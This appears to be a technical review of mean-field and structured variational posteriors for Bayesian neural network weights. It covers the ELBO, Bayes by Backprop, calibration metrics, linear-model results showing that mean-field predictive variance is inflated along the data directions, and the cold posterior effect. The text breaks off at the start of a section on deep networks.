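# Structured and mean-field variational posteriors for neural network weights, and their effect on predictive uncertainty

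## Bayesian neural networks and the factorised Gaussian posterior

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies a vector by a matrix of adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the training data, so the trained network gives one output per input. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the outputs of many settings drawn from it. The spread of these outputs measures how uncertain the answer remains given the training data.

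Interest in Bayesian neural networks comes largely from the poor confidence estimates of ordinary networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared an older five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

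The Bayesian construction starts from a prior $p(W)$, a distribution over the weights $W$ that the modeller fixes before seeing any data. An independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight is a common choice. Given training data $D$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the true posterior:

$$p(W\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid W)\,p(W)}{p(D)}.$$

Here the likelihood $p(D\mid W)$ is the probability of the observed outputs under a network with weights $W$, and the evidence $p(D)$ is the average of that likelihood over the prior. The prediction for a new input $x_*$ is an average over the true posterior,

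$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,W)\,p(W\mid D)\,dW,$$

which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, describe as an ensemble of infinitely many networks.

### Observation noise and model uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the observations are noisy or because there are too few of them. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates noise with a ruler. Each measurement of the same table will be slightly off, however many are taken. His example of model (epistemic) uncertainty is a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It does badly on cats, and more pictures of cats would fix this.

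Linear regression on fixed features $\phi(x)$ has an exact solution, in which the two kinds of uncertainty appear as separate terms. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, gives the variance of a new observation as

$$\phi(x_*)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x_*)+\sigma^2,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights under the true posterior and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the observation noise. More data shrink $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$ and leave $\sigma^2$ where it was. Predictive variance, in the sense that matters for comparing posteriors, is $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$ alone. Correlations between weights are the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, so this is the only term that they can change.

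### Fitting a simpler distribution

For a neural network nobody can compute the evidence $p(D)$, which is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Samplers such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoid the integral, but exact versions need several passes over the whole dataset for each sample. Variational inference picks a family of manageable distributions $q(W)$ and looks for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true posterior,

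$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W\mid D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(W)-\log p(W\mid D)\big].$$

The unknown true posterior still appears on the right. Bayes' rule allows the substitution $\log p(W\mid D)=\log p(D\mid W)+\log p(W)-\log p(D)$, and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D\mid W)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W\mid D)\big).$$

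The left side does not depend on $q$, so any change in $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence from the true posterior by the same amount. The ELBO involves only the likelihood, the prior and $q$, all of which can be evaluated or estimated. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO can never exceed $\log p(D)$, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. Its expected log-likelihood term rises as $q$ concentrates on weights that fit the data, while its KL term penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior.

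If the chosen family does not contain the true posterior $p$, maximising the ELBO returns the member $q$ that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. Because the expectation in this divergence is over $q$, it heavily penalises $q$ for placing probability where $p$ has almost none, but penalises it much less for missing a region where $p$ has plenty.

### Two numbers per weight

The most common family gives every weight its own Gaussian and makes all of them independent:

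$$q(W)=\prod_{i,j}\mathcal{N}\big(w_{ij};\,\mu_{ij},\sigma_{ij}^2\big).$$

The mean-field, or factorised, posterior stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters.

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, arrived at the factorised Gaussian posterior through data compression. A sender who has the inputs and the correct outputs transmits a network's weights, and then its errors, to a receiver who has only the inputs. Noisy weights need a shorter message, and the length needed for each weight is the KL divergence between its distribution and a prior that both parties share. Minimising the total message length amounts to maximising the ELBO. Hinton and van Camp considered only independent weights, and for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs they could compute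 the expected squared error without sampling during training.

Their small test used 105 training molecules, each with 128 measurements, and a network of 521 weights. The network's relative error, meaning its error divided by the error from always guessing the average, was 0.286. The same network without weight noise scored 0.967, and carefully tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, scored 0.317. However, the solution with the lowest training objective had a relative error of about 1.0, no better than guessing the average, and nearly all its weights were identical. They avoided this solution by multiplying the objective's weight term by 0.05 at first and raising the multiplier in steps.

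Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, estimated the expected log-likelihood by sampling weights from $q$ instead of computing it exactly, so the method could be applied to almost any network. With learned means and variances, his speech recogniser of 139,536 weights misidentified 23.8% of phonemes, against 27.1% with ordinary maximum-likelihood training. The gradient he used for the variances is an approximation unless the network models the data perfectly. Graves also found that predicting with only the most probable weights worked well in practice, but this uses the distribution only to prevent overfitting and discards the uncertainty estimate.

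Blundell and colleagues removed the approximation with a method they named Bayes by Backprop. It relies mainly on reparameterisation, which expresses a random weight as a fixed function of the learned parameters and of noise that does not depend on them.

1. Draw $\epsilon$, one standard Gaussian number per weight.
2. Set $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, with $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$ so that the standard deviation stays positive.
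3. Evaluate $f=\log q(w)-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w)$, a one-sample estimate of the negative ELBO.
4. Change $\mu$ and $\rho$ against the gradients
$$\Delta_\mu=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu},\qquad \Delta_\rho=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1+e^{-\rho}}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}.$$

Standard backpropagation supplies $\partial f/\partial w$, and the remaining factors take little compute. The gradients are unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average over the noise. The method doesn't need a closed-form KL term, so the prior can take almost any shape; Blundell and colleagues preferred a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the method performed about as well as dropout, which regularises a network by randomly switching off units during training.

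Mean-field inference is still in use, and *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) lists it among the practical ways to approximate the true posterior. The paper describes IVON, an algorithm that fits a Gaussian over the weights with updates much like those of Adam, a standard optimiser for ordinary networks. It also notes that a factorised posterior cannot capture correlations between parameters.

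### Sampling outputs instead of weights

Bayes by Backprop has a practical weakness. Training works on minibatches, small random groups of $M$ examples out of $N$, and if all the examples in a group share one draw of the weights, they share its noise as well. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, wrote the variance of the estimated log-likelihood as

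$$N^2\left(\frac{1}{M}\operatorname{Var}[L_i]+\frac{M-1}{M}\operatorname{Cov}[L_i,L_j]\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the log-likelihood of example $i$. A larger minibatch shrinks the variance term and does nothing for the covariance term. Drawing separate weights for each example would make the covariance zero, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so that remedy takes $M$ million random numbers per step.

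Their alternative, the local reparameterisation trick, relies on the fact that weights affect the likelihood only through the layer's outputs. Output $j$ for an input vector $a$ is the sum $b_j=\sum_i a_i w_{ij}$. A sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the separate variances, so

$$b_j\sim\mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_i a_i\mu_{ij},\;\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_{ij}^2\Big).$$

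One can draw $b_j$ directly instead of drawing the weights, which takes 1,000 random numbers per example rather than a million. The layer's output for any single example has the same distribution as before, but examples no longer share noise, so the gradients are less noisy. Gradient noise also falls because each random number now acts directly on one output, which makes its effect easier to isolate than that of one weight's noise among a thousand.

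This computation is simple because the factorised posterior makes the weights independent. If the weights into output $j$ depended on one another, the variance of $b_j$ would be the double sum $\sum_i\sum_k a_i a_k\operatorname{Cov}(w_{ij},w_{kj})$, which has a million terms for each output instead of a thousand. If weights into different outputs also depended on one another, the outputs would be correlated, and sampling them would require a 1,000 by 1,000 covariance matrix for every example.

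### The price of dependence

Storage is a worse obstacle than sampling. For a layer with an $m$ by $n$ weight matrix, Swiatkowski, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *The k-tied Normal Distribution*, count $2mn$ parameters for the factorised Gaussian and

$$mn+\frac{mn(mn+1)}{2}$$

for a Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix. With $m=n=1000$ the factorised posterior needs two million numbers and the unrestricted one about $5\times10^{11}$. At four bytes each that is two terabytes for a single layer, before any account of dependence between layers.

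However, the weights are dependent under the true posterior. Training data constrain only the combined effect of the weights on the output. If two inputs to a layer always rise and fall together, the data determine the sum of their weights but barely constrain the difference, so a higher value of one weight goes with a lower value of the other.

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp acknowledged that it was "not clear how much is lost" by leaving out the covariances. David MacKay had told them that the covariances were significant in a Gaussian approximation around the weights that ordinary training finds. They replied that training with independent noise is a different procedure, because correlated noise makes the cost function overestimate the information in the weights, and minimising the cost therefore favours settings where independence does little harm. This is a serious argument, since a large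 network has many settings that fit the data about equally well. It is an empirical question whether the optimiser finds such settings and whether the uncertainty there resembles that of the true posterior.

### Three common scores

Most papers on variational posteriors judge predictive uncertainty by some mix of three measures. One is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the sum, or often the mean, of $-\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$ over held-out examples. Confident mistakes increase it sharply. An example adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01. Guo and colleagues note the standard result that expected NLL is lowest only when the predicted distribution matches the true conditional distribution of the labels. However, NLL can get worse while accuracy improves, as happened late in the training of one of their CIFAR-100 networks,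 when test error fell from 29% to 27%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) checks whether predictions made with 80% confidence come out right 80% of the time. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

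In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) works through an example with nine predictions from a classifier of cats, dogs and toads. The example uses five equal-width bins, two of which are empty.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

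The ECE is $(2\times0.045+4\times0.0625+3\times0.2)/9\approx0.104$. Using ten bins instead of five raises it to about 0.176 for the same predictions, so small differences in ECE between methods are unreliable. A useless classifier can also get a perfect ECE of zero, for example by answering "cat" with 70% confidence every time when 70% of the pictures show cats.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether uncertainty is higher on inputs unlike the training data, such as photographs of clothing shown to a network that learned handwritten digits. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the term and its usual evaluation method come from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which used the probability of the predicted class as the score.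 The usual metric is the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of inputs, so a method can do well on it even if its uncertainties are all ten times too small.

None of these scores measures how close a variational posterior is to the true one. A network's prior is usually chosen for convenience, so the true posterior need not give the best NLL or ECE. A richer $q(W)$ might therefore improve every benchmark by regularising better or training more easily, without coming any closer to the true posterior, or it might come closer and score worse. Testing whether uncertainty is faithful, meaning that it matches what the true posterior of the same model and prior would give, requires comparison with an exact solution or a long HMC run.

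The few results that can be checked exactly do not clearly show whether modelling the dependence between weights makes predictive uncertainty more accurate. In a regression with twelve weights, Ober found that the factorised posterior distorted the error bars "only slightly", but it also led to an estimate of 0.092 for a prior standard deviation whose correct value was 0.155. The direction of the error is also disputed. Many researchers expect independence to make predictions too confident, but a June 2026 paper is titled *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*.

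## What ignoring correlations does to predictions in a linear model

Linear regression gives an exact answer to the question of whether independent weights make predictions too confident, because the true posterior is itself Gaussian and every quantity has a formula. The model is

$$y=w^\top x+\varepsilon,$$

where $w$ holds $K$ weights, the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision $\alpha$. Precision is the inverse of variance. The entries of $x$ can be raw inputs or fixed features of them, so the results also cover a regression network in which only the last layer is Bayesian.

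If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the training inputs, the true posterior has covariance $\Sigma=\Lambda^{-1}$, with

$$\Lambda=\alpha I+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X.$$

The prior adds $\alpha$ to each diagonal entry of the precision matrix $\Lambda$. The off-diagonal entries, which make the weights correlated, come entirely from the data.

### The best independent Gaussian

The KL divergence from a Gaussian $q=\mathcal N(m,S)$ to the true posterior $\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$ is

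$$\tfrac12\Big[(m-\mu)^\top\Lambda(m-\mu)+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda S)-\log\det S+\log\det\Sigma-K\Big].$$

The mean $m$ appears only in the first term, which is zero when $m=\mu$ and positive otherwise. The mean-field posterior therefore has exactly the right mean, and its average prediction at any input is also right. If $S$ is diagonal with entries $s_i$, the terms that depend on it are $\tfrac12\sum_i(\Lambda_{ii}s_i-\log s_i)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives

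$$s_i=\frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}.$$

Margossian and Saul build on this formula in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) and credit an earlier statement of it to Turner and Sahani's *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (2011).

The quantity $1/\Lambda_{ii}$ is the variance that weight $i$ would have if all the other weights were known exactly. The true variance $\Sigma_{ii}$, which is the diagonal entry after inverting the whole matrix, also includes the uncertainty about those other weights. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, give an example from time series, where each value is $\lambda$ times the previous one plus noise. The factorised Gaussian for two neighbouring values has $1-\lambda^2$ times the true variance, as if the other value were known. This is 19% of the true variance when $\lambda=0.9$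 and 0.2% when $\lambda=0.999$.

### Too little variance across the weights

Margossian and Saul prove that the mean-field variance $s_i$ of each weight is at most its true posterior variance $\Sigma_{ii}$. If the weights are not independent, the inequality is strict for at least one weight, so the total variance $\operatorname{tr}(S)$ is also too small.

A second way to see this uses the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. These are $K$ perpendicular unit directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ in weight space along which the true posterior varies independently, with variances $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K$. Let $c_{ik}$ be the squared $i$-th component of $v_k$. For each weight $i$ these numbers sum to 1 over $k$, and

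$$\Sigma_{ii}=\sum_k c_{ik}\,\delta_k,\qquad \frac{1}{s_i}=\sum_k\frac{c_{ik}}{\delta_k}.$$

The true variance of a weight is thus a weighted arithmetic mean of the $\delta_k$, while the mean-field variance is their harmonic mean with the same averaging weights. The harmonic mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and small values dominate it. If the $\delta_k$ are 0.01 and 1 with equal averaging weights, the arithmetic mean is 0.505 and the harmonic mean is about 0.02.

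How serious the shortfall looks depends on the measure. Margossian and Saul also consider entropy, which for a Gaussian is the logarithm of its volume plus a constant. Mean-field inference understates entropy too, and the gap equals the KL divergence that it minimises:

$$\mathcal H(p)-\mathcal H(q)=\frac12\sum_i\log\frac{\Sigma_{ii}}{s_i}-\frac12\log\frac{1}{\det C}.$$

Here $C$ is the true correlation matrix. The first term is the volume lost by shrinking each variance. The second is the volume gained by dropping the correlations, since a correlated Gaussian has less volume than an independent one with the same variances. When every pair of weights has correlation $\varepsilon$, each variance falls to $1-\varepsilon$ times its true value in high dimensions, but the entropy gap per weight goes to zero because the two terms nearly cancel. With 64 weights and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the variances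 are about half their true values, which on its own would lower the entropy by 0.34 nats per weight, but the actual gap is 0.025 nats per weight.

These inequalities apply to Gaussian targets. When Margossian and Saul tried non-Gaussian examples from the Bayesian literature, the factorised Gaussian sometimes overstated the variance of an individual variable but still understated the variances on average.

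### Too much variance where the data lie

Predictions depend on the weights only through $w^\top x$, so the relevant variances are $x^\top\Sigma x$ and $x^\top Sx$. If test inputs were equally likely to point in every direction, the average predictive variance would be proportional to the trace of the covariance, and mean-field inference would be overconfident. However, real inputs are usually concentrated in a few directions. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues analyse this case in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, which is also the source of the harmonic-mean form.

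Their argument begins with the direction $v_{\min}$ in which the true posterior has its smallest variance, $\delta_{\min}$. A harmonic mean cannot be lower than its smallest ingredient, so every $s_i$ is at least $\delta_{\min}$. The mean-field variance along $v_{\min}$ is a weighted average of the $s_i$, so it is at least $\delta_{\min}$ too. Since the prior has the same precision for every weight,

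$$\delta_k=\Big(\alpha+\frac{\gamma_k}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ for the same direction and measures how much data there is along it. The smallest posterior variance therefore belongs to the direction with the most data, the first principal component of the inputs. Mean-field inference is not confident enough there.

The errors in different directions also balance on average. Let $R_k=v_k^\top S v_k/\delta_k$ be the ratio of mean-field to true variance along $v_k$. These ratios sum to $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda S)=\sum_i\Lambda_{ii}s_i=K$, so their average is exactly 1. Odgers and colleagues write that they have no intuitive explanation for this, but a scaling argument gives one. Multiplying $S$ by a positive number $c$ changes the KL divergence only through $\tfrac12\big(c\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda S)-K\log c\big)$. Because $S$ is optimal, this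 expression must be smallest at $c=1$, which requires $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda S)=K$. The same condition holds at the optimum of any Gaussian family whose covariance can be freely rescaled, whatever correlations the family allows.

Their main theorem concerns test inputs distributed like the training inputs. The average of $x^\top A x$ over the $N$ training inputs is $\operatorname{tr}(X^\top X A)/N$, and $X^\top X=\sigma^2(\Lambda-\alpha I)$. Substituting $\Sigma$ and then $S$ for $A$ gives

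$$\text{true: }\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(K-\alpha\operatorname{tr}\Sigma\big),\qquad \text{mean-field: }\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(K-\alpha\operatorname{tr}S\big).$$

The mean-field average is larger by $\frac{\sigma^2\alpha}{N}(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-\operatorname{tr}S)$, so the excess predictive variance on familiar inputs is proportional to the total weight variance that the mean-field posterior misses. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) prove the same inequality without the harmonic means in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*.

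The theorem is about the average over training inputs, so mean-field inference can still be overconfident at particular ones. Both averages are at most $\sigma^2K/N$, so with far more examples than weights the excess is negligible next to the observation noise. The excess can be large when there are more weights than examples, which is common in neural networks. The analysis holds $\alpha$ and $\sigma^2$ fixed at their correct values. Harvey and colleagues show that learning such values by maximising the ELBO introduces further errors.

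### An example with 2 weights and with 1,024

Suppose the prior precision is 1 and all the training inputs lie along one unit direction $u$, adding a total precision of 20 in that direction. The true posterior variance is then $1/21\approx0.048$ along $u$ and remains at the prior value of 1 in every direction orthogonal to $u$.

Now let $u$ be spread equally over the weights, so that each component is $1/\sqrt K$. Each diagonal entry of $\Lambda$ is then $1+20/K$, so each mean-field variance is $1/(1+20/K)$, or $1/11$ with two weights. Because these variances are equal, the mean-field posterior has the same variance in every direction, both along $u$ and perpendicular to it.

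| Weights | Direction | True variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | along the data | 0.048 | 0.091 | 1.9 |
| 2 | across the data | 1 | 0.091 | 0.09 |
| 16 | along the data | 0.048 | 0.444 | 9.3 |
| 16 | across the data | 1 | 0.444 | 0.44 |
| 1,024 | along the data | 0.048 | 0.981 | 20.6 |
| 1,024 | across the data | 1 | 0.981 | 0.98 |

With two weights, most of the error is overconfidence in the direction that has no data. With 1,024 weights, the predictive variance is almost right in the 1,023 directions without data but about 20 times too large in the one direction with data, because the training data have hardly changed the mean-field uncertainty from the prior. The approximation's total variance is only 1.8% below the true total, so it looks excellent in weight space.

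A single measurement constrains the sum of all the weights, but a Gaussian with independent weights can reduce the variance of that sum only by reducing the variance of each weight. With 1,024 weights, matching the variance of the sum would make the variance too small in the other 1,023 directions, which the KL divergence penalises heavily.

Odgers and colleagues state in Proposition 5.1 that as $K$ grows, the mean-field predictive variance at any input $x$ approaches the prior's value, $\alpha^{-1}\|x\|^2$. This needs a condition on the length of the training inputs. Their set-up uses training inputs of the form $x=\epsilon\,(1,\dots,1)$, where $\epsilon$ is a random number with fixed variance, and their proof holds $\delta_{\min}$ constant while $K$ grows. But the squared length of such an input is $K\epsilon^2$, so each extra weight adds precision along the data direction and $\delta_{\min}$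 shrinks towards zero. The diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are $\alpha+\sum_n\epsilon_n^2/\sigma^2$, which does not depend on $K$, so the mean-field variance does not approach the prior's value as $K$ grows.

The limit is correct if the inputs keep the same length as $K$ grows, for example $x=\epsilon\,(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt K$, which is how the table scales them. If weights are added to the two-weight case without rescaling the inputs, the mean-field variance stays at $1/11$ while the true variance along the data shrinks. At 1,024 weights the true variance in that direction is $1/10241$, so the mean-field variance is 931 times too large. Perpendicular to the data, it is still 11 times too small.

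### Correcting the width with a temperature

If the mean-field posterior is too wide where predictions matter, a simple remedy is to make it narrower. A cold posterior does this by raising the likelihood and the prior to a power,

$$p_T(W\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid W)\,p(W)\big]^{1/T},$$

with a temperature $T$ below 1. In the linear model this multiplies $\Lambda$ by $1/T$. The mean stays the same, the true covariance becomes $T\Sigma$ and the mean-field covariance becomes $TS$.

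Many variational methods instead use a tempered posterior, which raises only the likelihood to the power $1/T$. This is equivalent to reducing the weight of the KL term in the ELBO. Tempering changes the posterior's mean as well as its width. In the 1,024-weight example, a tempered mean-field posterior has the correct variance along the data at $T=1/1024$, but the prior then has almost no influence, so the mean along $u$ moves from 95% of the least-squares estimate to almost 100%. Odgers and colleagues prefer the cold posterior when the goal is to match the true posterior, because it corrects the variance without changing the mean.

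A temperature multiplies every ratio $R_k$ by the same number. Since the ratios average 1, if one direction has a ratio above 1, others must have ratios below 1, and cooling makes those worse. The temperature that gives the correct variance in a given direction is the inverse of that direction's ratio in the table. It is 0.52 along the data and 11 across it with two weights, and 0.049 along the data and 1.02 across it with 1,024 weights. In the larger model, a posterior cooled to 0.049 has the correct variance for familiar inputs and a variance 21 times too small for unfamiliar ones. At any temperature, the mean-field posterior in this example gives the same predictive variance to all inputs of the same length, so among those inputs the variance cannot be used to detect OOD inputs better than chance. Only a posterior with correlations can be narrow in one direction and wide in the rest when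 those directions do not line up with individual weights.

Cooling too far does much less harm than not cooling at all. Suppose there are 1,024 weights, the noise variance is 0.1 and the training set is two inputs of unit length along $u$, which add a precision of 20 in that direction. For a new observation along $u$, the exact predictive variance is 0.148 and the mean-field predictive variance is 1.081. If outcomes follow the exact predictive distribution, the mean-field NLL is on average 0.56 higher than the exact NLL. Using only the posterior mean, the $T=0$ limit, gives an NLL only 0.04 higher. Ignoring model uncertainty does less harm here because the exact posterior variance along $u$ is much closer to zero than to the prior variance.

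Odgers and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 2 and 1,024 weights, averaged over 10,000 repetitions. For test inputs in the data direction, the best temperature was below 1 in both cases. It was much lower with 1,024 weights, where cooling also helped far more. They also tested inputs perpendicular to the data, made by setting half of the entries to $+1$ and half to $-1$ and rescaling to unit length. For these inputs, a warm posterior was better with two weights, and $T\approx1$ was best with 1,024.

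### Evidence beyond the worked example

Odgers and colleagues ran three more experiments, each further from the theorem's setting than the last. In the first, they fitted the curve $\sin(x)/x$ with a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, which were wide compared with the spacing of the data, so their values were strongly correlated. The exact posterior gave nearly the same error bars with 16 functions as with 1,024. Mean-field inference matched it well with 16 but gave greatly inflated error bars with 1,024. Ober's regression, where the factorised posterior distorted the error bars only slightly, was also small, with twelve weights.

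The second experiment used regression datasets from the public UCI repository, with 500 bell-shaped functions as features. To create unfamiliar test inputs, Odgers and colleagues sorted each dataset by one feature and set aside part of the ordered data. They split the rest at random into training and familiar test inputs, and repeated this 15 times. The true posterior can be computed here, so they could find which of 100 temperatures brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones. They measured closeness in several ways, including both directions of KL divergence and a direct comparison of predictive variances. On every dataset and by every measure, the best temperature for training inputs and familiar test inputs was below 1. For unfamiliar inputs it was higher, often above 1.

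This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it directly measures how faithful the uncertainty is on real inputs. But the model is linear in its weights and the features are fixed, so it tests whether the theory applies to real data, not whether it applies to neural networks.

In their third experiment, Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two neural networks on one-dimensional data from a sine wave. Both had two hidden layers, with 16 units per layer in one network and 512 in the other. Their average predictions fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider error bars where the data were. This agrees with the linear theory, but without an exact posterior for comparison, it is unclear how much of the extra width is error. They call this evidence preliminary, and also point out that the loss surface of a trained network is typically flat in most directions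 and steep in a few, the same shape that causes the problem in the linear model.

### The cold posterior effect in neural networks

Cooling was common in Bayesian deep learning long before this analysis. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "cold posterior effect" for the finding that predictions on held-out data are best at a temperature below 1. They listed variational papers that had multiplied the KL term by factors between 1/2 and $10^{-5}$, and sampling papers that had also used cold posteriors, two of them by accident. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at $T=1$.

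In their own experiments, they sampled weights with stochastic-gradient MCMC, a family of samplers that follow noisy minibatch gradients. They used a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, the ten-category counterpart of CIFAR-100, and a text model that judges whether IMDB film reviews are positive. The image classifier's accuracy and NLL improved clearly below $T=0.1$ and were still better at $T=10^{-4}$ than at $T=1$. The text model did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. At $T=1$, both models did worse than a single network trained normally.

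The linear theory cannot explain these results, because a sampler doesn't assume that the weights are independent. Wenzel and colleagues also ran several checks for sampling errors. The cold posterior effect persisted across minibatch sizes from 32 to 256. On small networks with data generated from the prior, where $T=1$ must be best on average, their sampler agreed closely with HMC and neither showed the effect. They concluded that the true posterior of these models predicts poorly, and asked why anyone should then approximate it more accurately. This challenges work on structured posteriors, because a more accurate approximation would then make predictions worse.

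One possible explanation for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same two architectures, using as much computation on CIFAR-10 as more than 60 million passes over the data in ordinary training. At $T=1$, the HMC networks had better accuracy and NLL than ordinary training and deep ensembles. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 disappeared. They suggest that augmentation effectively gives the model more data, so the posterior should be narrower than the one computed from the original number of examples.

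Augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect, because the film-review model of Wenzel and colleagues showed it without augmentation or similar tricks. Izmailov and colleagues found $T=1$ best for accuracy and NLL on that task, but they used a more exact sampler and a prior variance of 1/40, where Wenzel and colleagues had used 1, and either change could account for the difference. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* also cites work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted under a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation. Researchers still cool the posterior when they augment. For example, *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) sets $T=0.01$ for its augmented experiments because augmentation makes the likelihood inaccurate.

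Another explanation is that the likelihood doesn't suit the data. Image benchmarks tend to be built from pictures with clear labels, whereas a standard Bayesian classifier allows for a lot of label noise. Kapoor and colleagues, in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), illustrate this with CIFAR-100. If the model starts with no preference among the 100 classes and sees one label for an image, it gives that label an average probability of only $2/101$, about 2%. Cooling counts the label $1/T$ times, so at $T=0.01$ the probability rises to $101/200$, about 50%. This is only an intuition, because a network shares what it learns between images, but it shows how cooling can express a correct belief that the labels are reliable. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that dataset curation, an explanation Aitchison proposed, accounts for only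 part of the effect.

The remaining possible cause of the cold posterior effect is the prior. Wenzel and colleagues drew random image classifiers from the standard Gaussian prior and found that a typical one assigned almost every image to the same few classes. Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, which grew as they made networks deeper or wider. Noci and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), reproduced the effect with any one of those three factors alone, so it probably has no single cause.

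Odgers and colleagues accept these explanations and add their own. If the likelihood or prior is wrong, a cold posterior predicts better by moving away from the true posterior of the stated model. In their linear analysis, the model is right, and cooling helps because it brings the mean-field predictions closer to those of the true posterior. A good NLL at a low temperature is consistent with either explanation.

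*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* compares seven inference methods on three image datasets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. Replacing the Gaussian prior with one of three heavier-tailed priors made little difference, while the choice of inference method mattered much more. Both mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. Methods that train a small set of networks and push them apart to keep them diverse were much less sensitive to temperature.

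We would expect this from the linear theory, which also fits the results for a Laplace approximation. This method centres a Gaussian on the weights found by ordinary training and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. The version tested keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. In linear regression that gives exactly the variances $1/\Lambda_{ii}$, so its predictions should be too wide on familiar inputs for the same reason. It also improved with cooling, although less consistently across metrics.

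The study did not measure the distance to the true posterior, so a defect in the model may affect some methods more than others. It also tuned each method on a small grid, using validation accuracy. But even with cooling at the best temperature for each, the mean-field methods Bayes by Backprop and IVON were the weakest on the three datasets.

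## Factorised posteriors in shallow, deep and wide networks

In linear regression, the best factorised Gaussian approximation to the posterior has a formula. No such formula exists for neural networks, because their output depends on products of weights from different layers. Researchers have instead proved results for networks of particular shapes.

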